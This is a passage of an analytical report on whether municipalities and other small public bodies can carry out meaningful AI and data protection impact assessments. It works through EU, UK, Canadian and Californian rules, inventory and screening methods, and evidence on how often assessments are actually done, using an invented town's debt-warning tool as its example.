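# Can small public bodies carry out meaningful AI risk assessments?

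## What the assessment duty asks and what capacity it needs

An impact assessment is a document an organisation writes before it starts using a system, examining how the system could harm people and how to prevent that harm. The method began in environmental law and spread to data protection law, then to AI law. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada, laws or government policies now require public bodies to write one before they use certain kinds of software. Many of these bodies are small, such as municipalities, school boards and local agencies. They tend to buy their software ready-made, and few employ anyone who could examine it closely.

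In an invented town of 20,000 people, or about 9,000 households, the welfare department wants to buy software that flags households at risk of serious debt. The software would score every address using arrears on rent, energy, water and health insurance. Each month a social worker would phone the households with the highest scores and offer help. The intention is good, since debt is easier to deal with early. But the software also handles sensitive facts about people who never asked for help, its errors may fall more heavily on some neighbourhoods than on others, and nothing in it stops another department from using the same scores to look for benefit fraud. The town has a small IT team, one lawyer, and a data protection officer who comes in one day a week.

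### The three duties

The town already faces one duty under Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018 and which the UK keeps in amended form. The article requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) from any organisation, whatever its size, that plans to process personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One of its examples is the systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where the results are used to make decisions that significantly affect them. Scoring every household's finances comes close enough to that description that a careful official would treat a DPIA as required.

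The town must complete the DPIA before the processing starts. The DPIA must systematically describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The town must also consult its data protection officer, an adviser independent of management whom every public body has to appoint, and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the town must consult the national data protection authority before going ahead. The town can choose the format, though that may change in practice. In April 2026 the EU's data protection authorities published a draft standard form for comment, with fixed fields for the main elements of Article 35 (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*).

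Canadian government policy requires only federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), so a Canadian town has no duty to do one. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete the AIA before it puts an automated decision system into production. The AIA is a questionnaire about the project, the system, its algorithm, its data, the decision it supports and the steps the department has taken to reduce risk. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, which determines the department's other obligations, such as review by outside experts from level II upwards. The department must publish the result and revise it when the system's functions or scope change.

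The newest duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the EU's AI Act. It falls on deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use an AI system, as opposed to the suppliers that build or sell it. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an annotated online edition of the text, sets out, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and a few others such as firms that score people's creditworthiness. They must act before they first use a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, except for systems that help run critical infrastructure. For the debt tool, the six required contents would look roughly like this:

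- the town's own process, from the arrears data to the phone call, and how the tool fits into it in line with its intended purpose;
- how long the town means to use the tool and how often (say, monthly for three years);
- the groups likely to feel its effects, such as tenants, single parents or people who share an address with someone in arrears;
- the specific harms likely to reach those groups, in the light of the information that the supplier has to provide;
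- how people will oversee the tool, following the supplier's instructions for use;
- what the town will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible and where a resident can complain.

The town then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the AI market. The debt tool's place on the high-risk list is less certain than its need for a DPIA. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists as high-risk certain systems that control access to essential private and public services. The tool would probably belong there if its score decided who got debt counselling, but the supplier could argue otherwise if the score only prompts a friendly phone call.

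### When the FRIA duty starts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the FRIA duty for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act, to 2 December 2027. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and some older guidance still in circulation gives the original date. The regulation also sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, but the FRIA duty doesn't cover those. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, confirms the new date and adds that only one of the promised harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by then.

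A second date may matter more to small bodies. High-risk systems on the market before December 2027 stay outside the new rules until someone significantly changes their design, but suppliers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the regulation's preamble, a system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model was. So if another municipality started using the debt tool in 2026, and the design has stayed the same since, our town could apparently buy it in 2028 and owe no FRIA until 2030. Towns that buy established products will often be in this position. The DPIA duty applies throughout, so it is the only one of the three duties that the town can't postpone.

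The omnibus kept the six required contents but made them easier to supply. If a DPIA already meets one of the requirements, the town may now copy the relevant part into the FRIA or refer to it. The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the Act, must produce a template questionnaire that allows for this. The regulation sets no deadline for the template.

### Four kinds of capacity

It helps to divide the capacity for an assessment into four parts: time to do the work, expertise to understand the system, access to the facts about it, and authority to refuse it. The word "capacity" usually means money and staff, but a body can have one of the four without the others, and money buys some much more readily than others. A consultant brings time and expertise but can't make a supplier hand over test results or tell the head of welfare that the purchase is cancelled. A low-capacity public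 body is one that is short of at least one of the four, so a fairly large city can be one too.

The most direct evidence on municipalities' readiness comes from the Netherlands. *Uitvoeringsanalyse Digital Decade AI-verordening* (Schram, van Zutphen and van Beek, 2024), written for the Association of Dutch Municipalities (VNG), goes through the AI Act article by article to see what it would demand of the country's 342 municipalities. It concludes that they were not yet sufficiently equipped to carry out the Act effectively. The December 2024 analysis draws on several rounds of discussion in five groups of municipal experts (lawyers, IT staff, service managers, finance staff and AI specialists), so it is informed opinion and cannot show how many municipalities fall short or by how much. VNG also represents municipalities in their dealings with the national government, and the analysis asks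 for adequate compensation for the new work, so the association has some interest in finding them unprepared. Still, the specific shortages it lists are plausible, and the legislature has since accepted a milder version of this complaint by giving everyone sixteen more months.

The municipalities in the study reported that even the existing voluntary tool, the IAMA, took a lot of time and effort. The IAMA is the Dutch government's guided group discussion about human rights and algorithms, and at that point it involved many pages of questions and conversations with many people. The FRIA is only one of the tasks required for each high-risk system. Schram and colleagues list others, including appointing and instructing human overseers, checking whether the municipality's own data are relevant and representative, setting up monitoring, registering the system in an EU database and telling residents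 about it. Much of this would fall to the same few people. The analysis doesn't estimate what any of these tasks would cost. Schram and colleagues describe it as a qualitative first attempt and ask for a proper calculation.

Without such a calculation, we can only make a rough estimate for the invented town. A data protection officer who works one day a week has about 370 hours a year. If serious advice on one assessment takes 20 hours, which is a guess, ten new systems in a year would use more than half of that time, and the officer must also handle data breaches, residents' requests and staff training. At 40 hours each, the ten assessments would take more hours than the officer has, so the town would have to buy fewer systems or accept less thorough advice.

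VNG's *AI, Algoritmen en Gemeenten*, a position paper for municipal leaders, points out that the tight budgets and staff shortages municipalities face also make AI attractive to them. The municipalities with the most reason to automate may therefore have the least time to check what they are buying.

Assessing AI requires breadth of expertise as much as depth. According to the Dutch analysis, a manager who buys a new application should involve someone with AI expertise, the privacy officer, the information security officer, the information manager, and the purchasing, IT, finance and legal staff. A city can fill these eight roles with different people, but in a town of 20,000 several are likely to be combined in one person or left unfilled. Schram and colleagues also found that awareness of AI's capabilities and risks was only beginning to develop, and that knowledge of the Act was even more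 limited. They recommend a dedicated AI compliance officer, but accept that in smaller municipalities this will mean extra tasks for an existing employee.

Staff who don't know the rules could add to a town's legal duties by mistake. If they used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT instead of the specialised product to decide who qualifies for assistance, the town could become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on much heavier obligations, including product certification. The European Union has meanwhile relaxed the Act's rule on staff knowledge. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

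Small buyers are weakest in their access to facts. Three of the six parts of a FRIA explicitly rely on material from the supplier: the intended purpose, the information on risks and the instructions for human oversight. Schram and colleagues report that municipalities depend on their software suppliers even to find out which of their systems contain AI. The AI is often one component of a larger package, and a supplier may add it to a service that the municipality bought years ago, so Schram and colleagues want contracts to require suppliers to announce such changes. The VNG position paper presents an invented scenario for discussion, in which a municipality buys an algorithm that sets property values for tax and asks how it calculates them, and the supplier answers that the method is intellectual property. The scenario isn't evidence of how often suppliers refuse, but it shows what kind of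 refusal the association thinks its members should prepare for.

The evidence is thinnest on authority to refuse. Schram and colleagues assign responsibility for the FRIA to line management, meaning the department that runs the process. For the debt tool, that is the welfare department, which also wants the tool. The data protection officer can advise against the purchase but cannot veto it. The law does require refusal in a few cases. A municipality may not use a high-risk system that the supplier has failed to register in the EU database, and the Dutch analysis expects this to become a ground for excluding bids. Schram and colleagues also mention dropping a system when the municipality's own data turn out to be too poor for it, and advise deciding this early, at the time of purchase. A right to refuse is much less useful once the town has signed a three-year contract and stopped using its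 old process.

### Four tests of a meaningful assessment

A town could fill in every heading the law prescribes and still protect nobody. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes a manual meant to prevent this by making FRIAs a real part of how organisations govern their systems. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had earlier explained why the problem is hard to avoid. Selbst gives impact assessments two purposes, which are to make an organisation think about social harm early enough to act on it and to leave a record of decisions and tests from which regulators can learn. But the assessors need information that only the maker of the system has, so the maker keeps considerable discretion over the result. Organisations then interpret the duty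 through their ordinary concerns, such as profit and avoiding liability, which undermines the first purpose.

Selbst was writing about technology companies that assess their own products. A town that buys a product has different ordinary concerns, such as a deadline, a councillor's promise or a subsidy that expires in December, and the discretion now lies with an outside party. The argument still applies, and the problem is, if anything, worse. Combined with the legal texts, the argument yields four tests. An assessment is meaningful if it passes all four, and box-ticking if it does not.

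The assessment has to be specific to the system and its use, so text that would fit any town and any tool does not meet the duty. The GDPR requires a systematic description of the processing, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer to describe its own processes, the groups affected in that particular context and the specific risks to them.

The assessment also has to rest on evidence, but Article 27 only requires deployers to take the supplier's information into account, not to run tests of their own. One reason to ask for more is Selbst's second purpose, since nobody learns anything from a record without tests. Another is that the town can't tell from the supplier's accuracy figure how many of the flagged households will be flagged wrongly, unless it also has local numbers. Suppose 450 of the town's 9,000 households have serious debts. The tool finds 360 of them and wrongly flags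 855 of the other 8,550. It has classified 8,055 households correctly, so the supplier can truthfully advertise about 90% accuracy. Yet 855 of the 1,215 households on the list have no serious debt, so about seven in ten phone calls go to people who don't need one.

Someone independent of the project then has to review the assessment. The GDPR provides for this through the data protection officer, and Canada's directive through expert review at all but the lowest impact level. The FRIA has no equivalent. The supervisory authority receives the results, but the AI Act doesn't require the town to wait for a reply or to seek anyone else's opinion first. The test is stricter than the AI Act here because of the discretion that Selbst describes. The people who want the system are poorly placed to notice what they have left out.

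Finally, the assessment must be able to change the decision. All three duties require it before use, which makes sense only if the outcome is still open. The GDPR also requires the body to consult the regulator when a high risk remains. The AI Act has no explicit rule that a bad FRIA should stop a purchase, so a body has to make that possible itself, mostly through the timing of the assessment.

The sentences below, all invented, could come from the town's assessment of the debt tool.

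| Test | A sentence that fails | A sentence that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "The system may involve privacy risks for vulnerable groups." | "Tenants who pay a private landlord in cash never appear in the arrears data, so the tool will miss them." |
| Evidence | "The supplier's tool is 90% accurate." | "We ran the tool on last year's records. It flagged 1,215 households, of which 360 had serious debts." |
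| Independent review | "The project manager has checked this assessment and found it complete." | "The data protection officer, who had no part in the purchase, advised us to leave out health insurance arrears. We have done so." |
| Could change the decision | "The tool went live in March, and this document describes the safeguards." | "If more than half of the households flagged in the trial have no serious debt, the town will not sign the contract." |

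The town would not sign, given the figures in the evidence row. The sentences that pass are also the ones somebody could check and find false, which matters more than their style. A language model can write fluent, specific-sounding risk paragraphs for any town in seconds, so good prose is no longer evidence that anyone did the work.

### Whether a weak assessment is worse than none

A poor assessment may do damage as well as being less useful than a good one. Councillors and residents who hear that the town has assessed the tool will reasonably assume that someone looked for problems, and they'll stop asking about them. An official who had doubts will have to argue against a signed document. The work also takes scarce hours that could have gone into, say, testing the tool on last year's records.

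The design of the FRIA adds to the damage a poor assessment can do. The duty applies to the first use of a system, and afterwards the deployer has to update the assessment only when it considers that something has changed. A bad FRIA can therefore stand more or less indefinitely. Deployers may also rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the supplier's own, so one town may use another's empty assessment as evidence. They are now also allowed to draw on the DPIA, so faults in a weak DPIA can carry over into the FRIA.

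Selbst makes a serious case for the other side. Even if organisations resist the first purpose and change little about their systems, the paperwork still serves the second, because a record can be useful without full compliance. Selbst also argues that the habit of documenting can, over time, change what people in the field regard as normal. A routine form makes somebody write down that the system exists and who is responsible for it, and it gives a journalist or regulator something to request. Under the AI Act, a summary also goes into the EU database. A town with no spare staff might manage to complete a short form, which is why Schram and colleagues urged the Dutch government to press for a simple EU questionnaire that takes little effort.

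Both arguments seem right about different forms, depending mainly on what happens to the questions the town can't answer. Suppose the supplier won't say how often the tool makes mistakes in each neighbourhood. The official can write "supplier declined to provide error rates" with almost no effort, and then the council can see the gap before it votes and the next town knows what to ask for. But if the official pastes in a reassuring line from the brochure because the field is compulsory, the council votes believing that someone has checked the error rates.

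## Listing AI systems and deciding which need an assessment

Before the town can assess the debt tool, someone has to notice that the town is about to use it. That is easy when there is a tender and a contract, and harder for most other software. So the work starts with an inventory of the systems the public body uses, followed by screening, a short check to decide which of them need a full assessment. A system that drops out at either step gets no assessment.

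A public body may know little about its own software. For *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments of algorithms that profile people or detect fraud. Eindhoven wanted to suspend the request, saying that it was too large and that only one employee knew the algorithms concerned. A month later it replied that it used no such algorithms. Bagchi finds it strange that the city judged the request too large before establishing that it had nothing to send, and suspects that it wanted to refuse from the start. A more charitable reading is that nobody could answer until that employee had looked, in which case the city would have been unable to reply if that person had resigned.

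Bagchi reports that a striking number of the ten cities also found it hard even to list their high-impact algorithms, though they have far more staff than our town. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, studied Dutch public service agencies that use software to pick out cases for checking. Some of the eleven agencies they interviewed were still working out which of these tools they had. Their wider survey drew only 36 complete replies from 86 agencies, so they treat its results as indicative.

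### Building the inventory

A small body can usually start from records it already has. These are its list of software contracts, its IT staff's list of installed applications, and the record of processing activities it keeps under the GDPR, which sets out what personal data it uses and why. One person can merge these and go through the result with each department, asking which programs produce a score, a ranking, a flag or a recommendation about a person, and what a colleague then does with it. This works better than asking "Do you use AI?", because people tend to think of chatbots and answer no. Each program that produces such an output needs an entry with the supplier, the data, the decision it feeds into, the employee responsible and the date of the last check.

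The source lists also have gaps. Bits of Freedom examined the same ten municipalities in 2022 and found that their records of processing were often incomplete and out of date. Even complete lists would miss many AI systems, because they record purchases and planned projects, and public bodies often start using AI in other ways.

An AI system can arrive as a feature inside software the body already has. Suppose a town bought a case-management package in 2019 and the supplier's latest update ranks the cases by urgency. There is no new contract, so nobody asks whether the feature needs an assessment unless the supplier announces the change. Sometimes the need for an assessment depends on a setting. The California Science Center, a state museum, declared its security camera software as a high-risk automated system and later withdrew the declaration, in part because the automated features were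 switched off and it had no plans to use them, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). That seems reasonable as long as the features stay off, so the list entry should record which features are off and who can turn them on.

Tools that staff adopt themselves are even harder to find. A free chatbot in a browser involves no contract, installation or invoice, so the only way to find it is to ask staff, who have to feel safe answering. Small experiments can also become serious without a new purchase. In spring 2025 one campus of the California State University was developing a customised GPT, a language model set up for a particular task, to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. The university ended the trial that October and also declared it to the state, which it could do only because somebody had noticed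 that a general writing tool had become a hiring tool.

Official rollouts of office assistants raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Lewisham, a London borough, has given all its staff access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Stein (2026), in *Hi, how can I help?*, an article on the local news site Salamander News, reports that the council has an AI policy but refused to release it. The council has no AI steering group and doesn't report on its use of AI to councillors, and a group inside the IT department approves new projects. The policy may still be a good one, and the article doesn't show that Lewisham skipped an assessment. But Copilot would be a single entry in an inventory, while staff could use it to tidy up a letter, summarise consultation responses or analyse objections to a building plan, which put different people at risk. A few of the council's reports include a note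 that staff used Copilot and checked the results, but outsiders can see little else.

Southwark has published its AI policy and runs a monthly steering group. A town of 20,000 probably can't keep a monthly group going, but it could list the uses it allows for its AI assistant and require a new entry whenever someone wants to use the assistant on files about individual residents.

Older rule-based systems are left off lists because people don't think of them as AI. Most of the algorithms that Bagchi examined were simple filters, such as one that picks out everyone whose assets exceed the legal limit for a benefit. Software that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside the AI Act, but the duty to carry out a DPIA depends on how people's data is used, whatever the technique. Bagchi also points out that written rules can carry prejudice just as a trained model can. One Californian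 health agency withdrew its funding portal from the state's list partly because the portal used no AI, statistics or data analytics to determine eligibility. This follows Californian law, but a town that wants to catch everything it may have to assess should first list every system that sorts people, then ask which law applies.

Public lists have the same problem of differing definitions. The Dutch algorithm register, a national website on which public bodies can publish the algorithms they use, held 1,074 entries in September 2025. Amsterdam had 66 of them, while Breda and Nijmegen had none. Rotterdam had 18, although the city's own audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms. Registration is voluntary, and municipalities decide what belongs. Only some register their parking-check software, though according to Bagchi nearly all of them use it. The absence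 of entries is therefore weak evidence that a municipality uses no algorithms.

### Screening with the nine criteria

Once the town has its list, it has to decide which entries need a DPIA. The usual method is to check each entry against the nine criteria in the *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), has kept the criteria as tick-boxes in the draft standard form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). Processing that meets two criteria normally needs a DPIA, and in some cases one is enough. The more criteria it meets, the more likely it is to be high-risk. Planned safeguards don't count at this stage, so the town can't leave a box unticked because it intends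 to encrypt the data.

Suppose the town wants to screen two systems. The first is a chatbot on its website that tells residents which bin to put out. It uses a resident's postcode to look up the collection calendar and stores nothing. The second is the debt tool.

| Criterion | Waste-collection chatbot | Debt early-warning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | No | Yes, it predicts serious debt |
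| Automated decisions with legal or similar effect | No | Depends on whether the score decides who gets help |
| Systematic monitoring | No | Probably, since it checks every address each month |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | No, only a postcode | Yes, unpaid bills, including health insurance |
| Large scale | Perhaps, with many users but hardly any data on each | Yes, every household in town |
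| Matching or combining datasets | No | Yes, rent, energy, water and health insurance |
| Vulnerable people | No more than any service open to everyone | Yes, people in financial trouble |
| New technology | Perhaps, if it runs on a language model | Perhaps, depending on the method |
| Blocking a right, service or contract | No | Not while it only leads to an offer of help |

The debt tool clearly meets five criteria, so it passes the threshold of two however the other four are judged. An official could settle that in ten minutes. Two of the eleven algorithms on which Bagchi received documents were similar tools, early-warning systems for debt in Amsterdam and Groningen. Bagchi also found that municipalities do not always clearly separate help from enforcement. If the town's fraud inspectors obtained the scores, the tool could also meet the criteria on significant decisions and blocked services.

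The chatbot is a harder case because it doesn't clearly meet any of the criteria, but a cautious official could tick both scale and new technology, and two ticks normally mean a DPIA. The Working Party's examples show that meeting two criteria doesn't always require one. A single doctor's patient files meet two, sensitive data and vulnerable people, and still don't normally need a DPIA. An online magazine that sends a daily digest to a long mailing list doesn't need one either. The official can reasonably conclude that a chatbot using a postcode and a calendar doesn't put anyone at high risk. But the Working Party asks a body that decides against a DPIA in a case like this to write down its reasons and the data protection officer's view. If the body can't tell whether a DPIA is needed, it should do one.

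The chatbot's rating also applies only to its current version. The town might later let residents use it to report a missed bin, or to ask for help because they can't carry one to the kerb. The chatbot would then collect names, addresses and information about disabilities, and it would need a new screening.

Public bodies need to check separately whether a system requires a FRIA, using the list in the AI Act. A system can need a DPIA but not a FRIA, so it makes sense to record both answers in the same place.

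### Why low ratings are tempting

Screening is the easiest stage at which a body can avoid work, because it rates its own system and a low rating ends the task. Even a poor DPIA requires a town to consult the data protection officer and keep a document that a journalist can ask for, whereas wrongly rating a system as low-risk may leave nothing but a ticked box. On the earlier guess, assessing the debt tool would take 20 to 40 hours of advice from the data protection officer, plus the welfare department's own share of the work. The department that would have to do that share usually also supplies the screening answers.

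The Netherlands Court of Audit investigated 70 central government organisations and concluded that they have an incentive to classify their AI systems as low-risk. The incentive probably exists because the AI Act attaches extra conditions only to systems with a high rating. The organisations had rated their own systems, most of them as "minimal risk". Many of these ratings were probably right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text. But a reader of the list can't tell from the label which ratings are right.

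Officials can give a system a low rating in good faith. Many of the agencies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed believed that the software only decides which files staff look at first, and that officials then handle each file like any other. Anyone who accepts this can leave the criterion on significant decisions unticked. The argument has some support from the Dutch data protection authority, which accepts that risk selection needs no special law as long as consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement. Still, a person the tool selects gets an inspection that their neighbours don't. Bagchi adds that people tend to go along with a computer's suggestion, so an official may not read a flagged file like any other.

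Lack of knowledge also makes a small body more likely to underrate a system's risk in good faith. Drouen and colleagues judged that large agencies seemed to know enough about their risk-selection tools, but that the agencies as a group did not.

### California's empty list

California has twice asked its agencies whether they use high-risk automated systems, and got different answers. A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to report every year on all "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. These are systems that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for instance on employment, education, health care or criminal justice. For the first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department contacted 204 agencies. Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system.

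Journalists at CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers the state government, quickly found systems that might have belonged on the list. The corrections department gives most prisoners a score for their likelihood of reoffending, and one of the programs it uses, COMPAS, has been reported to be racially biased. The employment department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people around the end of 2020, after Thomson Reuters software scored their claims for fraud. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The department refused to say whether it still used the software. The legislature's staff had also estimated that assessing algorithms of roughly this kind would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with a list that contained no systems.

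Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that it was up to each agency to interpret the law and that the technology department knew only what agencies reported. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the department advised anyone who needed help interpreting the law to contact their own legal counsel. The first example it gave was a system that recommends approving or denying benefits, which is similar to a fraud score that delays a claim.

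In June 2026 the second report listed six high-risk systems in use. Three, including COMPAS, assess prisoners and people on parole. The others were the unemployment fraud software and two programs at the California State University, one that supervises exams remotely and one that detects AI-written text. The law's definition had not changed, and KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The first answer was therefore wrong under the state's own later interpretation of the law.

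The technology department attributes the longer list to closer questioning, including meetings with agencies. But the meetings it describes were with agencies that had already declared a system, so they could only shorten the list. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems, and several of these withdrawals look sound, such as the museum cameras and a tool for analysing draft laws. Publicity probably also helped lengthen the list. Only four agencies declared a system that stayed on it, and CalMatters had named two of them, the corrections and employment departments, the year before.

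Neither of those departments is small, so a shortage of staff can't be the main explanation for the first report. The result seems to depend more on who decides what the words mean and whether anyone checks. The same could easily happen in small bodies, but we can't tell from the Californian reports because the law exempts local governments and school districts. It also exempts the courts and the University of California. Stocktonia (2026), a local news site, reports that CalMatters is now compiling its own inventory of state and local systems.

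### Keeping a light screening honest

Even so, assessing every system would take a small body too long. Suppose the invented town lists 150 programs. If assessing each one took the data protection officer 20 hours, the work would take 3,000 hours, or about eight years for an officer who works one day a week. A 15-minute screening of all 150 takes less than 40 hours and leaves most of the officer's year for the systems that could hurt someone. A long screening form would also give departments a reason not to mention their software. So a quick check is the right design for a small body, provided someone can catch wrong answers.

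Default lists remove some of the discretion. The GDPR already requires each national data protection authority to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA. If "scoring residents' finances" is on the list, a junior employee can apply it without any technical knowledge, and the head of welfare has much less room to argue. According to the law firm Matheson, a proposed Digital Omnibus regulation, separate from the one on AI, would create a harmonised EU-wide list of processing activities for DPIAs. The Council of the EU agreed its position on the proposal in October 2026, but the proposal isn't yet law. A department can still get around a list by calling its scoring tool a "prioritisation aid", so lists work better when they name uses and effects rather than technologies.

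Where the list doesn't settle a case, it helps to record the reasons for the decision. The EDPB's draft form has boxes for the reasons to carry out a DPIA, but a body that decides against one has no reason to open the form, so the town needs a short record of its own. An entry such as "Low risk, a human decides" is close to useless. "The chatbot receives only a postcode, stores nothing and has no access to residents' accounts" takes no longer to write, and a colleague can check it against the settings. Almere, another of the ten Dutch municipalities, shows why a rating needs facts to support it. It first told Bits of Freedom that it used no algorithms that the AI Act regards as high-risk. A city that used several profiling or fraud-detection algorithms but rated them leniently could have given the same answer. Only when the researchers asked again did they learn that Almere used none.

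The Californian process lacked sample checks, in which somebody outside the department concerned takes a few of the systems with a low rating and screens them again. Suppose that 130 of the town's 150 programs have a low rating and that 13 of those ratings are wrong. If the checker draws ten of the 130 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about two in three. Drawing from welfare, enforcement and schools is better still, because a wrong rating does the most harm there. At an hour each, ten checks take little more than a working day. The data protection officer is the obvious person to do them, unless the officer approved the original ratings.

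## How often the assessments are done

Screening identifies the systems that need a full assessment, and uptake is the share of those systems that have one. Public bodies rarely publish how many systems need an assessment, and often don't publish how many have one. Usable counts exist for the UK, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States, but none of them separates small bodies from large ones. They mostly cover cities and national departments, which have more staff than our invented town and should find the work easier.

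### British councils before the duty began

In late 2016 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, invited local councils to answer questions about how they managed information, and 173 replied. In the results, published as the *Local Government Information Governance Survey* (2017), 114 councils (66%) said they carried out privacy impact assessments, the forerunner of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and 59 (34%) said they did not. The GDPR did not require DPIAs until May 2018, so the 59 were not breaking it. Clarke (2017), the ICO's head of good practice, warned them in *Information Governance Survey* that they would have to change their practice.

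A "yes" in this survey is weak evidence of how often councils do assessments. The ICO asked whether a council assessed the privacy risks of new processes or projects, but not how many projects it had or how many it had assessed. A council that had written one assessment in 2014 could truthfully answer yes. Only 76 councils had a policy on these assessments, so at least 38 of those that said yes had no written rule about when to do one. Just 30 councils had a complete register of the information they held, and 42 had none at all, so few could have worked out what share of their projects they had assessed.

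The reported 66% covers only the councils that replied, out of roughly 400 in the UK of the kind the ICO invited. If none of the others did assessments, the true share was under 30%, and if all of them did, it was about 85%. It was probably below 66%, because a council with nobody in charge of information governance is less likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The ICO also left out parish and town councils, the lowest tier of local government, and didn't break down the answers by council size.

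### Dutch central government in 2024

In a 2024 investigation by the Netherlands Court of Audit, 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. By their own account, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems.

This doesn't mean that more than half of the required assessments were missing. Many systems on the list may not have needed one, because 167 were still experiments, the organisations had already stopped using 141, and most served mainly internal processes. Some of the systems counted as having had their opportunities weighed against their risks may also have no assessment on paper, since that phrase could describe a conversation in a project meeting. The first error would overstate the share of missing assessments and the second would understate it, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

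The Netherlands Court of Audit also reports that 88% of the organisations used no more than three systems. The heaviest users were the police, with 23, and the national employee insurance agency, with 10. If about 62 of the 70 organisations used at most three systems and only the police used more than ten, the total couldn't exceed 279. The 88% figure must therefore be based on a narrower count than the 433, presumably of systems in current use.

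Most of these bodies were therefore beginners with AI, even though they belong to the national government. A municipality with two or three systems is in a similar position. Staff who assess one system every year or two get little practice and may have to relearn the method each time. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because they had never set any goals. Without goals, it's hard to weigh a system's benefits against its risks.

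Outsiders had little chance of checking any of these answers, because the organisations had published only 5% of their systems in the national algorithm register.

### The ten largest Dutch municipalities in 2025

Bagchi's study for Bits of Freedom is stronger in one respect, because it relied on documents rather than municipalities' descriptions of themselves. The Dutch open government law entitles anyone to request existing documents but doesn't oblige an authority to write new ones, so Bagchi couldn't demand a list of algorithms from a city that didn't have one. The request covered algorithms that the city had used since January 2022 in social services and enforcement. Such algorithms nearly always need a DPIA, so a missing one is more informative here than in the Court of Audit's figures.

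A municipality has four weeks by law to decide on a request and can extend this by two weeks.

| Municipality | Response to the request |
|---|---|
| Nijmegen | Sent documents within the legal time limit |
| Groningen | Sent documents within a few weeks |
| Amsterdam, Utrecht | Sent documents three to four months late, including some on algorithms outside the request |
| Rotterdam | Never replied, but published some documents seven months after the request, too late for the study |
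| The Hague, Breda | Stayed in contact, but had sent nothing after more than six months |
| Tilburg | Had no assessments, though it used some algorithms that the request covered |
| Almere, Eindhoven | Replied that they used no such algorithms |

The four cities that sent usable papers were Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht, and the papers covered eleven algorithms. Seven look for people breaking rules. Two of those concern welfare fraud, two organised crime, two property enforcement and one errors in the population register. The other four are meant to help people, two by spotting debt early and two by matching jobseekers to vacancies. Even among these algorithms, Bagchi reports, far from all had a DPIA. Some had only a description of the algorithm, its purpose and its data. The report doesn't give the exact number, so we can't calculate an uptake rate for the eleven.

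Leaving out Almere and Eindhoven, eight cities may have been required to do assessments. Four had done at least one, Tilburg had done none, and we don't know about the other three, although Rotterdam's late publication suggests that it had something. So between four and seven of the eight largest users had assessed at least one such algorithm. A city with ten of these algorithms would count even if it had done only one DPIA.

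Tilburg is the clearest failure. The city had thirteen algorithms in the national register and no DPIA for any of the processes in which it used them. Some probably didn't need one, since only nine were active, with two retired and two in development, and none was a profiling or fraud-detection tool. The more serious gap is that the algorithms that did fall under Bagchi's request must have been missing from the register. To its credit, Tilburg admitted that it had no assessments and offered to talk about its use of algorithms.

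Eindhoven may have used no profiling algorithms, but its reply that it had no documents is weaker evidence of this than it would be from a city that reliably did its assessments. The Dutch data protection authority had Eindhoven under intensified supervision from March 2023 to March 2025, in part because it had skipped mandatory privacy scans.

A late answer to an information request doesn't prove that a municipality has no assessments. Bagchi cites a 2024 study by the municipal association VNG in which only 18% of municipalities handled all their information requests on time. The Hague may have good DPIAs but an overloaded team handling requests. Bagchi's study shows only that nobody outside The Hague could find out within six months whether it had them.

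### Canada's AIAs and the 409 systems

AIAs are easier to count in Canada because departments must publish them. Since an April 2023 amendment, departments have had to do so before launching the system, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

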